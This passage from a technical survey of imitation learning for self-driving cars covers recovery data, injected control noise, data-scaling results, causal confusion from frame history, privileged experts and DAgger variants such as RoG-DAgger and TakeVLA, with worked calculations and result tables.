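
For the drifting car in the earlier example, the target is 30 metres ahead, the distance the car covers in two seconds at 15 metres per second. The car is 0.20 metres to the right of the lane centre, which puts the target 0.20 metres to its left, and the heading error of half a degree adds 30 × sin 0.5° = 0.26 metres. The total offset of $y=0.46$ metres gives an arc with a radius of about 970 metres. A car with a wheelbase of 2.8 metres follows this arc with its front wheels turned left by a sixth of a degree, which is the label missing from the steady driver's logs.

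The arc reaches the lane centre at an angle of about 1.3 degrees, so a car that kept following it would cross to the other side. The label is correct only for the first moment of the return, and the dataset needs examples from other displacements and headings to cover the rest.

Shifting an image in software also introduces errors, because nearby things should shift more than distant ones. If the camera moves one metre sideways, a lane marking 10 metres ahead shifts by 5.7 degrees, but a tree 50 metres ahead shifts by only 1.1 degrees. A single camera doesn't measure distance, so DAVE-2's software treated everything below the horizon as flat ground. This works for lane markings but distorts parked vehicles. Neural reconstruction avoids much of this error because its 3D model includes distances.

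### Moving the trajectory or disturbing the driver

In 2018, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale at Waymo developed ChauffeurNet, which took a top-down drawing of the map and the detected road users as input, so they had no camera image to warp. They moved the car sideways and turned it at one point of a recorded trajectory, then fitted a smooth curve from the original start through the displaced point to the original end. The curve up to the displaced point became the car's history, and the rest became the label.

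Such a curve can run through a parked car, because the fit ignores traffic. ChauffeurNet kept these cases and added handcrafted losses that penalised overlap with other objects and leaving the road. The policy learns from these losses by ordinary gradient descent instead of trial and error, but they are still numerical scores of its driving, so ChauffeurNet as a whole was not strictly reward-free. Training on the perturbed trajectories without the added losses would have been reward-free.

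DART, a method that Laskey and colleagues published in 2017, instead adds random noise to the expert's commands during recording, so the car drifts and the expert corrects it. The recorded label is the action the expert intended, so nobody has to compute the correction separately. Too little noise leaves the expert near the usual path, while too much produces states that the policy would never reach. DART therefore trains a policy, measures how far its actions differ from the expert's, and uses noise of about that size for the next recordings.

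Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, used a simpler recipe in CARLA. Their expert was a program that kept steadily to the lane centre, at 35 km/h on straight roads. In each second of recording there was a 10% chance that the software would start adding this disturbance to the steering:

$$s(t)=\sigma\gamma\,\max\left(0,\ 1-\left|\frac{2(t-t_0)}{\tau}-1\right|\right)$$

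The noise has a random sign $\sigma$. It begins at time $t_0$, rises linearly to its peak $\gamma=0.15$ and falls back to zero after a duration $\tau$ of 0.5 to 2 seconds. The training set left out the drift and kept the expert's reactions to it. Such noise is easy to add in a simulator, but few people would want it in a car that a human is driving through traffic.

Image shifts, side cameras and control noise use no score, so training with them is strictly reward-free as long as the expert is also reward-free. Versions of these methods are still in use. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) train on slightly displaced camera views. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) pushed a simulated car off its line at junctions and labelled the way back.

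### A repair that did not carry over

Gao and colleagues tested whether recovery data improves a policy's own driving. They started with the lane-keeping model from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The model was not designed for turns at junctions. They froze its image encoder and trained the remaining 5% of the weights. Training on human driving logs raised the share of turns it passed in the AlpaSim simulator from 19% to 51%. A second stage of training, on corrections in states that the policy itself had reached, raised this to 76%.

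Then they added the recovery data, which made up a quarter of each training batch for 12,000 steps. A control version trained for just as long without the new data. In 27 AlpaSim turns with an artificial push, the version with recovery data drove 23 without incident and the control drove 14. On turns without a push, the version with recovery data was no better than the control in AlpaSim or in two other photorealistic simulators, Odyssey and HUGSIM, and on HUGSIM it lost 17 percentage points.

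The policy had partly learned to follow the navigation route back to the lane. When Gao and colleagues shifted the route sideways by 1.75 metres, the policy's plan moved by 38% of that distance, about twice as far as the control's. This harms driving on Odyssey, where the supplied route can be metres from the lane at corners. The policy now passed two of 12 Odyssey turns that it had previously driven cleanly, but it passed 11 when given a route that matched the lane.

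Randomly displacing the route during training removed the extra dependence, and the policy still recovered from 21 of the 27 pushes. Two policies trained this way also passed 8 and 9 percentage points more Odyssey turns than the policies they started from. Most of this gain came from the extra training steps, since a control trained for equally long without new data also achieved most of it. In studies that compare a policy only with its earlier version, this effect would go unnoticed.

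The starting policy had already learned from its own states, so the experiment shows only what recovery data from artificial pushes adds after that training. It doesn't show whether such data would help a plain clone. Most versions also had only one training run.

The kind of disturbance also matters. Gao and colleagues rotated the car by 4 degrees as it entered a junction, and three models failed 3 of 17, 5 of 27 and 14 of 44 turns that they otherwise passed. A sideways shift of 5 cm caused one failure in 176 runs. The comparison is uneven, because a 4-degree heading error, if uncorrected, puts the car about two metres off course after 30 metres. Still, a dataset with only sideways displacements leaves out heading errors, which are more dangerous.

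A correction's usefulness also depends on where it leads. *SimScale* (2025) compared simulated training data whose labels return to the recorded human path with data whose labels follow a path chosen by a planner. Across four driving models, returning to the human path helped only when there was little simulated data, and the benefit levelled off earlier and at a lower level than with the planner's paths. Every return ends on the same recorded path, so adding more of them adds little variety. The planner's paths vary more, but a planner that rates candidate paths introduces an indirect reward.

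### Three hours of chosen routes

A team can choose more carefully what the expert demonstrates, instead of adding pushes. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (Kieto, 2026) describes a small project that broadened its demonstrations in three stages. A policy trained on about seven minutes of manual driving could follow the road in one town, but about one run in ten ended in a collision. The second stage extended the recordings to several hours.

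For the third stage, a program went through the starting points on two maps and worked out which manoeuvres were possible at the next junction. It placed the car up to 25 cm and 3 degrees off its normal position and let CARLA's autopilot drive for 30 seconds. It kept a recording only if the car had completed a manoeuvre still needed for the collection. Because the program selected recordings by which way the car went and not by how well it drove, the selection doesn't introduce a reward.

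The final policy trained on 448 of these recordings, totaling 3.3 hours. According to Kieto, it drove for hours without a collision on both familiar and new routes, and also drove in a town not in the training data. It sometimes left the road and came back, although the recordings contained no deviation larger than the starting offsets.

The tests had no traffic, and Kieto did not log the runs, so there are no failure rates to compare. The amount of data and the expert also changed between the three stages, along with the coverage. A controlled comparison of policies trained on 7 minutes, 30 minutes, 1 hour and 3.3 hours is only planned so far. The project shows that a clone can drive for a long time on an empty road after little training, but not how much of this is due to the choice of routes.

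The offline measurements show how hard it is to balance a dataset. The recordings covered the manoeuvres evenly, yet 89% of the training windows show straight driving, because the car spends most of a 30-second recording approaching and leaving a junction. The policy's error stayed about twice as high on right turns as on straight road. Kieto expects closed-loop failures mainly in turns.

The recoveries may have little to do with coverage, because the policy can return to the road by steering towards points it is given along the lane centre. It received 25 of these points, computed from the simulator's map and the car's exact position, and the recording software had also drawn them into the camera images. Kieto identifies this problem and proposes removing the inputs one at a time, but has not yet done so.

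### Whether failures fall as the data grow

Industrial datasets are thousands of times larger. Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained camera-based policies at NVIDIA on 16 to 8,192 hours of driving, doubling the amount each time. They fitted the final displacement error, relative to its value at 16 hours, with the curve

$$E(h)=0.543+1.358\,h^{-0.396}$$

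where $h$ is the number of hours. The curve gives 0.69 at 256 hours and 0.58 at 8,192 hours, and it can't fall below 0.543 however much data the policy gets. Naumann and colleagues estimate that a further improvement of 1% would take about 4,000 more hours, and one of 5% about 273,000. A larger image network reached the same error as the smaller one with 63% less data.

Closed-loop driving stopped improving with much less training data than open-loop error did. Naumann and colleagues tested the policies on two simulated highway scenarios with little traffic and measured the average distance before the car left the drivable area. This distance rose until 256 hours of training data and then stayed at about 1 km, even though the fitted open-loop error fell by another 16% between 256 and 8,192 hours. The plateau remained when they used larger networks or altered the training images to look more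 like the simulator's. They attribute it partly to covariate shift. The tests covered only lane keeping in simulated images, so the 256-hour figure may not hold for other roads or systems.

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also reports a plateau, using policies that receive the positions of vehicles instead of images. Collisions and departures from the road fell as training scenes were added, then levelled off after about 20,000 nine-second scenes, or 50 hours of driving. A policy trained by reinforcement learning had much lower failure rates with at most 10,000 scenes, but it had both a reward and closed-loop training, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two helped.

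A much larger study at Waymo suggests otherwise. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models on up to 447,000 hours of human driving and found that closed-loop failures kept falling as a power law of training compute, toward a fitted constant. They increased model size together with the data, so the result doesn't show what more data would do for a model of fixed size. By their formulas, the best use of ten times more compute is to train a model with 4.3 times as many weights on 2.8 times as many examples.

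The Waymo test was also more forgiving of compounding error. Each run lasted 30 seconds, and the policies received detected objects and a map, so they never had to interpret an unfamiliar image. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver. The two progress criteria partly measure imitation itself, so it is less surprising that they improve with the imitation loss. The study is still good evidence that plain imitation can keep improving in closed loop when both model and data grow, but it did not test whether this holds over a long drive.

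More training on existing data can increase failures. *Lao Siji*, a version of openpilot for AlpaSim, tested a longer period of offline imitation. Of the versions compared, the one trained this way had the lowest displacement error but added the most runs that scored zero for a failure the car had caused. Removing one block of additional imitation samples improved the driving score by 0.033. Gao and colleagues obtained a large gain from logs, but they were giving a lane-keeping model its first examples of turns, from which it had much to learn.

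### The car that stops and never restarts

Codevilla and colleagues found a case in which more data made the driving worse. They trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of demonstrations from a single simulated town. In another town with new weather and no traffic, the policy trained on 10 hours completed 91% of its routes and ran out of time on 4%, while the policy trained on 100 hours completed 55% and ran out of time on 42%. In the training town with familiar weather, both completed over 96%.

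Many of the late cars were standing still. They failed in the same way as the policy described earlier, which keeps braking because it repeats its previous action, except that here the misleading input was the car's speed. While the expert waits at a red light, nearly every frame pairs zero speed with no acceleration. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem, and it became more frequent as the amount of training data increased.

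The extra hours contained many more stops but no new streets. With them, the share of lights that the car crossed on red fell from 47% to 27% in the training town but rose from 64% to 78% in the new town and weather. The decline in performance also depended on the image network's starting weights. When these were random instead of learned on photographs, the policies trained on 100 hours generally did best, but they still did worse than the best pretrained ones.

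As a partial remedy, Codevilla and colleagues also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the camera image. This forced it to use visual cues such as free space, bends and traffic lights, and so to depend less on the speed input. In the new town and weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty roads and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. The dense-traffic results varied widely between runs, and some cars still failed to restart. The extra task needs only recorded speeds, not a reward signal.

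Such results depend heavily on chance. Two of their policies were trained with the same data and settings but different random seeds, and one often drove into other vehicles while the other stopped too much. A curve of failures against the amount of training data would be hard to trust if each point came from a single training run.

### Why more past frames can make driving worse

Speed and recent history are both useful to a driver. History can show whether the car ahead is slowing, but it also contains evidence of what the expert was just doing. A policy given a sequence of camera frames can therefore learn to copy its previous action even if it never receives that action as an input.

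Suppose an expert drives at 25 metres per second and once a minute catches up with a lorry travelling at 10 metres per second. The expert then brakes at 3 metres per second squared for five seconds to match the lorry's speed. Recorded at 10 frames per second, each minute has 600 frames, and the expert brakes in 50 of them.

The first policy receives only the current image. Choosing when to brake from the size of the lorry is difficult, so it is wrong at random in 5% of frames, or 30 of the 600 frames in a minute. The second policy also receives the previous half second of images. Braking slows the car by 1.5 metres per second in that time, which is visible in how fast the road passes. This policy brakes if the car has been slowing and otherwise doesn't. It is wrong when the expert starts or stops braking, which is about two frames in 600, or 0.3%, so its loss is far lower.

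In closed loop, the first policy brakes jerkily. It misses two or three of the 50 braking frames, which leaves the car less than 1 metre per second too fast, but it can correct this in the following frames because the lorry is still in view. The second policy approaches at constant speed. Its history shows no slowing, so it doesn't brake. The next half second also shows no slowing, so it still doesn't brake, and the car hits the lorry.

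A real network would mix the two strategies. But once it has learned the shortcut, only two frames a minute help teach it when to start braking, and ordinary training averages these with the other 598 frames. Recording more hours from the same expert would not change that proportion.

Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine described the general problem in 2019 as causal confusion. In their example, a car has a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that sees the light can predict braking almost perfectly, but because the light is a result of braking, the extra information makes the policy drive worse. Their remedy was to train a policy that can work with different subsets of the inputs, then find the right subset either by asking the expert about selected states or by letting the policy act and comparing its scores. Asking the expert can be strictly reward-free,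 while comparing scores uses a reward to choose the inputs, even though the policy is still trained by imitation.

Tests on recent systems show that a policy can get fairly far with such shortcuts. A small network listed by Nguyen and colleagues, which receives the car's own state but no camera images, scores 65.6 on NAVSIM, against 86.4 for their best camera-based model and 94.5 for human drivers. The difference between the two models is smaller on Waymo's open-loop benchmark, where they score 7.31 and 7.76. When Jeon and colleagues removed random vehicles from simulated scenes, their driving models did worse, although emptier roads should be easier. The models had apparently used the other vehicles as cues for something besides avoiding them.

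The simplest defence is to leave out the history. Naumann and colleagues did so because past motion can be such a strong clue to future motion that a policy gives too little weight to the road. However, they kept the current speed and acceleration, and the acceleration alone shows whether the car is braking. History isn't always harmful, since the Waymo models received five seconds of it and still improved in closed loop. A low validation loss doesn't show whether history harms a particular policy, because relying too heavily on past motion lowers the loss too.

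### When the expert sees more than the student

Some demonstrations are impossible to imitate well because the expert reacts to things that the policy can't see, like the pedestrian behind the van in the earlier example. Nguyen and colleagues examined this mismatch in CARLA and changed a privileged teacher so that the student policy could imitate it.

The new expert, LEAD, builds on PDM-Lite, the rule-based expert mentioned earlier. PDM-Lite brakes even for road users that the student can't see, whereas LEAD ignores road users and traffic lights outside the student's camera view. RoG-DAgger, a method based on expert corrections, likewise aligns the expert's field of view with the student's.

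PDM-Lite also knows every vehicle's exact speed and acceleration, so it can safely pass through gaps that would be reckless for a student working from images. LEAD brakes for visible hazards nearby even if the exact calculation predicts no collision, and it drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain. When turning across oncoming traffic, it treats the other vehicles as larger than they are. LEAD scored 73 on Longest6 v2, the same as PDM-Lite, so these changes did not make it a better driver.

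The third mismatch is that the expert follows a dense path, while the student receives only a target point ahead. Researchers had already noticed that such students steer straight for the point, a behavior known as target-point bias. If the point is in the next lane, the student may head for it regardless of the vehicles in between. If it is behind the car, as can happen in a roundabout, the planned path may become unusable.

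Nguyen and colleagues traced the bias to two causes. A single point says little about a manoeuvre with several steps, and the student's network, TransFuser v5, brought it in at the last stage of planning, through a small module that had little access to the scene. They removed this module and fed the point in earlier, together with the features from the cameras and laser scanner. Then they supplied three points, the previous, current and next one. The changes build on each other:

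| Version | Longest6 v2 driving score | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Student trained on PDM-Lite | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| Student trained on LEAD | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| Target point fed in earlier | 40.7 | 87.3 |
| Three target points | 42.1 | 89.3 |

The first step is the most informative because the student's network and the amount of data stayed the same. Demonstrations from an equally good driver raised the score on the long routes by half. On the short Bench2Drive routes the gain was just over a point, so a team that tested only on those routes might have dismissed the change. The last step's gain on Longest6 v2 is within the variation between runs.

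Using behaviour cloning alone, with a larger network, more sensors and 73 hours of data instead of 40, the student reached 62 on Longest6 v2 and 95 on Bench2Drive. It completed 87% of the Bench2Drive routes without an infraction, compared with 97% for the expert. As Nguyen and colleagues describe it, the expert brakes according to rules about predicted collisions and nearby hazards rather than by rating candidate trajectories, so it contains no obvious reward. But engineers wrote those rules and adjusted them for CARLA, so they still had to define good driving even though they didn't need to write a reward function.

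The gains were smaller in unfamiliar surroundings. On routes averaging 12 km in Town13, a CARLA town excluded from the training data, the student's distance-normalised score was 4.0, compared with 2.1 for TransFuser v5 and 58.5 for the expert, PDM-Lite. The student scored 14.7 when the training data included Town13, so unfamiliar streets explain only part of the gap between the student and the expert.

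Weakening the target-point bias also made the student leave its route more often, even as most other infractions declined. The old student steered toward the target, which brought it back to the route after a deviation, much as the route input did in Gao and colleagues' experiment. The new student was trained only on driving along the route and slightly displaced views of it, and Nguyen and colleagues report that it struggles to return from larger deviations. They suggest DAgger or reinforcement learning as the next step.

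## Does it help when an expert corrects the states the policy reaches?

Pushes, noise and displaced views cover only the deviations that engineers thought to include. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) finds the missing states by letting the policy drive, then has an expert label them.

### The DAgger loop

Ross and colleagues define the procedure for an expert $\pi^*$ and a growing dataset $\mathcal{D}$:

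1. Let the expert drive. Store every state $s$ it visits in $\mathcal{D}$ with its action $\pi^*(s)$, and train a first policy $\pi_1$ on $\mathcal{D}$.
2. Run the current policy $\pi_i$ in closed loop and record the states it reaches.
3. Have the expert label each of these states with the action it would take there, $\pi^*(s)$.
4. Add the labelled states to $\mathcal{D}$ and train $\pi_{i+1}$ on all of $\mathcal{D}$.
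5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for $N$ rounds and keep the policy that does best in validation.

In the drift example, the first rollouts contain frames in which the car is 20 cm right of centre. The expert labels them with the slight left steering that the steady driver's logs lacked. The retrained policy steers back, but it may hold the wheel too long and cross the lane centre at an angle. The second round records that error, and the expert labels those frames with steering that straightens the car. Because the rollouts supply the errors, nobody has to guess in advance how far to push the car. The older data stay in the dataset so that learning a new correction doesn't erase an earlier one.

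Early policies may drive so badly that they reach states no later policy will reach. Ross and colleagues therefore let the expert share the controls during data collection. At each step of round $i$, the expert acts with probability $\beta_i$ and the policy with probability $1-\beta_i$, and $\beta_i$ shrinks each round. In their experiments, the simplest schedule, in which the expert drives the first round and only supplies labels after that, often worked best.

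The linear bound on extra cost discussed earlier depends on an expert that can label any state, including states that no competent driver would get into. The training loop also has to let an unfinished policy make mistakes, which is unsafe on public roads. A human who labels recorded frames afterwards has to choose a steering angle without feeling how the car responds. In a simulator, a program can act as the expert, and crashes do no physical damage.

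### Experts that can label any state

*Learning by cheating* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) made this practical in CARLA with a privileged teacher. CARLA's handcrafted autopilot first drove for about four hours. A network learned to copy the autopilot from an overhead map that showed the exact positions of lanes, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians. It then taught a student network, which received only a camera image, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left". The teacher didn't have to learn to interpret camera images, and it could label any state the student reached.

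The teacher could also label every command at once. While the student was halfway through a left turn, the teacher could output the path for turning right from the same spot. In an unfamiliar town and unfamiliar weather, a student trained with the teacher's labels only on the recorded drives reached its goal in 16% of runs. DAgger raised this to 64%. Labels for all commands, without DAgger, raised it to 96%, and using both raised it to 100%.

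DAgger therefore added 48 percentage points by itself but only 4 once the student had the extra labels, a form of supervision that Chen and colleagues compare to data augmentation. The recorded drives contained no noise, so the starting point was unusually weak. The test was also lenient, since collisions and running red lights did not count as failures. In dense traffic and familiar weather on a newer version of CARLA, the student succeeded in 51% of runs, its teacher in 46% and the autopilot in 60%. A student trained this way is unlikely to drive much better than the expert behind its labels.

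This training is reward-free, or very nearly so. The training program showed the student difficult frames more often, but it chose them by imitation loss, not by how well the car drove. Engineers had to define good driving only in the autopilot's rules.

CARLA's newer scenarios, such as passing roadworks through oncoming traffic, required a better expert, and PDM-Lite became a common choice. According to *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024), it plans a path, predicts where other road users will be over the next two seconds if they keep their current controls, and proposes a speed that suits the vehicle ahead. It then simulates its own car at that speed and sets the target speed to zero if the car's outline would overlap another vehicle's. Because PDM-Lite tests only one proposal, this yes-or-no check works like the rule "brake if the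 path is blocked", though a strict reader could still call it a very coarse score.

PDM-Lite drives well, with a driving score of 97.02 on Bench2Drive, but its demonstrations aren't necessarily good training labels. By default it slows for pedestrians hidden behind parked vehicles. Zimmerlin and colleagues adjusted it to brake later and more sharply, about 4 metres from a pedestrian in plain view. The expert's pedestrian collision rate didn't change, but students trained on the new demonstrations hit about a quarter as many pedestrians as those trained on the old ones.

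In another reported case, a student failed to brake for a pedestrian at night. The expert, which knows where the pedestrian is, would have slowed down before the headlights reached the pedestrian. The student couldn't see the pedestrian and kept its speed, so when the pedestrian appeared, the student was in a state the expert had never been in. DAgger would record this state and have the expert label it.

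### Corrections that come too late

An expert that drives almost perfectly from the start of a route may still give poor labels in situations created by another driver's mistakes. Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RoG-DAgger* using SimLingo, a camera-based policy trained on PDM-Lite's demonstrations. About 78% of the failures they analysed on Bench2Drive involved a collision.

SimLingo drove CARLA's training routes until it crashed, and the expert, PDM-Lite, then produced a plan for each frame from the last two seconds before the crash. A motion model predicted where the car would go if it followed each plan. In 29.6% of these frames, the car would still have collided. In the last second alone, the share was 43.2%. If both figures come from the same crashes, with equally many frames in each second, the share in the earlier second was about 16%.

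When PDM-Lite predicts a collision, it brakes fully along its existing path, which doesn't prevent the crash if the obstacle is too close. For example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 16 metres to stop. If it starts braking 15 metres before a stopped lorry, it hits the lorry at 14 km/h. A small swerve might have prevented the crash, but PDM-Lite doesn't evaluate swerves. A student trained on these labels therefore learns to brake in a straight line even when that can't prevent a crash.

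The new expert looks for a way around the obstacle when braking isn't enough. It shifts the threatened part of the path sideways in steps of 20 cm, up to 3 metres, and simulates the car following each version with the same controller that will drive it. Outside junctions it combines the shift with full braking. Inside junctions, where a stopped car may block crossing traffic, it also tries half and a quarter of the current speed. It tries higher speeds first, then smaller shifts, and uses the first plan that avoids every predicted collision and doesn't stray too far from the lane.

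The same simulation determines when the expert takes over. SimLingo keeps driving as long as braking would still prevent the collision, so it can reach the states that its own errors lead to. When braking is no longer enough but a shifted path would still prevent the collision, the expert takes over if the predicted collision is less than a second away. If the collision is between 1 and 1.5 seconds away, the search for such a path first has to succeed in two of four consecutive frames. If the search fails and the collision is less than a second away, the expert takes over anyway and brakes.

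These takeovers prevent crashes that would also have supplied useful data. Zhong and colleagues therefore made a separate set of runs in which SimLingo drove until it committed an infraction. They kept the two seconds before each infraction, labeled with the new expert's plans, and the expert's recovery in the two seconds after it. To address cases where the car stops and never restarts, the expert also took over in all runs if SimLingo had stood still for ten seconds while the expert would have driven on.

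The new expert plans only around road users within SimLingo's 110-degree front view. If SimLingo collided with a vehicle it couldn't see, Zhong and colleagues discarded the frames in which the vehicle was out of view. The restricted view probably explains much of why the new expert drives worse than PDM-Lite. The new expert's driving score is 93.41 on Bench2Drive and 55 on Longest6 v2, where PDM-Lite scores 73.

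### A better student from a worse driver

The collection produced about 51,000 frames, or 43 minutes of driving, which made up three quarters of the samples in a single round of retraining. The resulting policy has a driving score of 90.34 on Bench2Drive and completes 73.51% of the routes without an infraction. It started from a version of SimLingo that Zhong and colleagues had retrained with a newer language model, which scored 86.59 and completed 66.36%. The driving score therefore rose by 3.8 points and the success rate by 7.2 percentage points. Zhong and colleagues compare their results with the original SimLingo, at 85.07 and 67.27%, which gives differences of 5.3 points and 6.2 percentage points.

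| Training added to SimLingo | Bench2Drive driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.59 | 66.36% |
| DAgger with PDM-Lite | 87.85 | 66.66% |
| RoG-DAgger, only frames after a takeover | 88.05 | 68.04% |
| RoG-DAgger without shifted paths | 88.71 | 68.94% |
| RoG-DAgger without the simulated takeover test | 88.65 | 69.86% |
| RoG-DAgger without the restricted view | 88.96 | 69.86% |
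| RoG-DAgger, complete | 90.34 | 73.51% |

DAgger with PDM-Lite, the better driver of the two experts, barely changed the success rate. That version also lacked the new takeover test, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the expert. It still shows that labelling the states the policy reaches isn't enough if the labels come too late or depend on information the policy can't see.

The differences between the partial versions are too small to rank the individual changes. If each of the 220 routes were an independent trial, chance alone would typically shift a success rate near 70% by about 3 percentage points. The difference between plain DAgger and the complete method is more than twice that.

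On Longest6 v2, the driving score doubled from 22 to 44 and route completion rose from 70% to 88%. Errors have more time to accumulate on these longer routes, so we would expect a larger gain if the corrections reduce compounding. But the driving score multiplies penalties, so the same drop in infractions per kilometre raises the score more on a long route. Behaviour cloning on LEAD's demonstrations, with more sensors and no corrections, scored 62 on the same routes. A team with a weak policy may gain more from better demonstrations and sensors than from DAgger, though nobody has compared the two approaches with the same network.

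The corrections also raised the success rate on Fail2Drive's altered routes from 55% to 66%, while the rate on the ordinary routes stayed at about 80%. The retrained policy often stopped when a vehicle blocked the whole road, which it had not encountered in training, but it still drove into an unfamiliar wall on most attempts. In scenes that look unusual but call for normal driving, its combined score fell from 86.8 to 80.7, which Zhong and colleagues attribute to excessive caution near oddly arranged roadworks.

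A plan that passes the simulation may still fail, because the simulation assumes that other road users don't react to the car. If the search fails, the crash may still have been avoidable, because the expert tries only a limited set of paths.

RoG-DAgger trains on an imitation loss but uses a reward indirectly. The expert rejects plans that collide or stray too far, then ranks the rest by speed and by the size of the shift. One could rewrite that ranking as a score without changing the labels. Infractions also determine which frames enter the dataset, and Zhong and colleagues focused data collection on routes where SimLingo had performed poorly.

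### The second before a takeover

An expert that takes over shows what to do from that moment on, but the mistake came earlier. *Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with language in TakeVLA, a system built on SimLingo. SimLingo can produce a short description of its next manoeuvre before it outputs a path, and the description influences the path. For the one second before each takeover, TakeVLA's training data contain a warning, such as an instruction to stop at once, but no path or speed. Zhong and colleagues object that two states with the same warning can need very different plans, so they label each frame with a path and a speed.

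In TakeVLA, the expert PDM-Lite takes over from SimLingo for 2.5 seconds if SimLingo fails to slow behind another vehicle, if a collision is less than a second away at constant speed, or if the car is stuck in traffic. Each of three rounds yields about 50,000 frames. One round's frames would make up only 1.6% of the data if they were simply added to the 3.1 million original frames, so training samples them more often. A share of 20% worked best in the first round, and performance fell as the share rose towards 100%. Zhong and colleagues used 75%, so the best share probably depends on the frames and the length of training.

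After these supervised steps comes reinforcement learning. A program reconstructs each takeover scene in a simple simulator without camera images, where the other vehicles replay their recorded motion. The policy produces eight outputs for the scene, and each earns at every simulated step $\tau$ the reward

$$r_\tau=-\lVert x_\tau-x_\tau^*\rVert-30\,c_\tau$$

Here $x_\tau$ is the car's position, $x_\tau^*$ is the expert's, and $c_\tau$ is 1 during a collision and 0 otherwise. A step in collision carries the same penalty as being 30 metres from the expert. The update makes outputs with an above-average total for their scene more likely, so TakeVLA has a handcrafted reward in its training loss.

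In the first round, most of the improvement came before this stage:

| Training so far | Driving score | Success rate | Average time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 84.79 | 64.84% | 7.23 s |
| With takeover frames | 86.22 | 68.52% | 7.56 s |
| With clearer language labels | 86.73 | 68.04% | 7.53 s |
| With warnings before takeovers | 87.25 | 68.35% | 7.99 s |
| With reinforcement learning | 87.79 | 68.81% | 8.16 s |

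The supervised steps contributed 2.5 of the 3 points gained in driving score. The takeover frames also raised the success rate more here than PDM-Lite's corrections did in Zhong and colleagues' test. TakeVLA's expert usually steps in before a collision, which may explain some of the difference, but both effects are about as large as the noise.

Gao, Liu and colleagues also removed the collision term, leaving a reward for staying near the expert's path. Without that term, the driving score was 87.22, no better than without reinforcement learning, and the average time to collision fell to 7.54 seconds. Any gain from reinforcement learning in the first round therefore seems to depend on an explicit collision penalty.

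After three rounds, TakeVLA reached a driving score of 89.72 and a success rate of 73.73%, about the same as RoG-DAgger. Each round included reinforcement learning, so the final figures don't show what the supervised steps would have achieved alone. The average time to collision stopped improving after the first round. Gao, Liu and colleagues suspect this is because the expert has information about road users outside the front camera's view.

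According to Yang and colleagues, most recent driving systems that use a teacher after the initial imitation stage combine it with reinforcement learning, and the teacher keeps the policy from drifting too far.

### Correcting the steering and leaving the brakes alone

Methods that depend on CARLA have to work with its synthetic images and scripted traffic. *Lao Siji* instead applies DAgger in AlpaSim's reconstructions of real roads. It starts from openpilot, which can already follow another vehicle. Before any training in the simulator, leaving the road or the route caused about three and a half times as many failures as front collisions, so the corrections address the path rather than braking.

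The teacher is a small geometric program with access to a map. It takes the centre line of the route, shifts it by up to half a metre to match the human driver's position in the lane, and computes a curve from the policy's state back to this line. For a car that starts parallel to the line at a distance $d_0$, the standard smooth curve of this type is

$$d(t)=d_0\,\big(1-10\tau^3+15\tau^4-6\tau^5\big),\qquad \tau=t/H$$

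where $H$ is the time allowed for the return. The largest sideways acceleration is about $5.8\,d_0/H^2$. The teacher uses the shortest of 2, 2.5 and 3 seconds that keeps lateral acceleration within 4 metres per second squared. On a straight road, a car 1.2 metres off the line gets 2 seconds. At 3 metres off, a return in 2 seconds would need 4.3 metres per second squared, so the car gets 2.5 seconds.

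The teacher gives no label if the car is more than 5 metres or 60 degrees off, or if the curve would pass an obstacle more closely than the human did. Its labels only keep or raise the planned speed. In two of the five collection rounds, the policy's states received no labels, and a clearance penalty applied instead whenever the planned outline of the car came within 30 cm of a road edge or another vehicle in its path. This penalty can push the plan sideways but can't shorten it, so the policy gains nothing by stopping. After each round, training restarts from openpilot's original weights and uses all the data so far, as DAgger prescribes.

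A run scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays at least 4 metres from its route. Otherwise the score rises with progress and reaches 1 at 80% of the human driver's distance. The average over 433 test scenes was 0.377 for openpilot as shipped, 0.766 after offline training on human logs and 0.907 after the corrections. The scenes that scored zero divide by cause as follows, with averages over three training runs for the corrected policy:

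| Version | Left road or route | At-fault front collision | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| openpilot as shipped | 132 | 38 | 77 | 247 |
| After offline training | 56 | 15 | 20 | 91 |
| After closed-loop corrections | 16 | 15 | 4 | 35 |
| Corrected, without the lead-vehicle limit | 19 | 76 | 8 | 103 |

The corrections removed most of the remaining path failures but none of the front collisions, which fits a teacher whose corrections never include braking. A rule outside the trained policy prevents many front collisions by limiting the car's speed according to openpilot's estimate of the vehicle ahead. Without this limit and two minor rules written for the challenge, the number of scenes with a front collision rose to 76.

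The corrections also help without these rules. When the simulator followed the policy's raw plans, the score rose from 0.466 after offline training to 0.785 after the corrections. Corrections had a similar benefit in the turn experiment described earlier, which also started from openpilot.

### How far the corrected policy carries

Four of the other models tested had never trained in AlpaSim, so their low scores there are partly due to unfamiliar images. The fifth, py123d_garage, is a version of TransFuser that the challenge's organisers had trained in the simulator. EPDMS is an extended version of NAVSIM's PDM Score.

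| Model | AlpaSim score | Zero-score scenes | HUGSIM score | Odyssey score | NAVSIM EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.119 | 349 | 0.327 | 4.6 | not given |
| AutoVLA | 0.185 | 299 | 0.280 | 13.6 | 89.2 |
| DrivoR | 0.349 | 217 | 0.322 | 24.4 | 90.1 |
| WA-JEPA | 0.331 | 245 | 0.461 | 36.2 | 91.7 |
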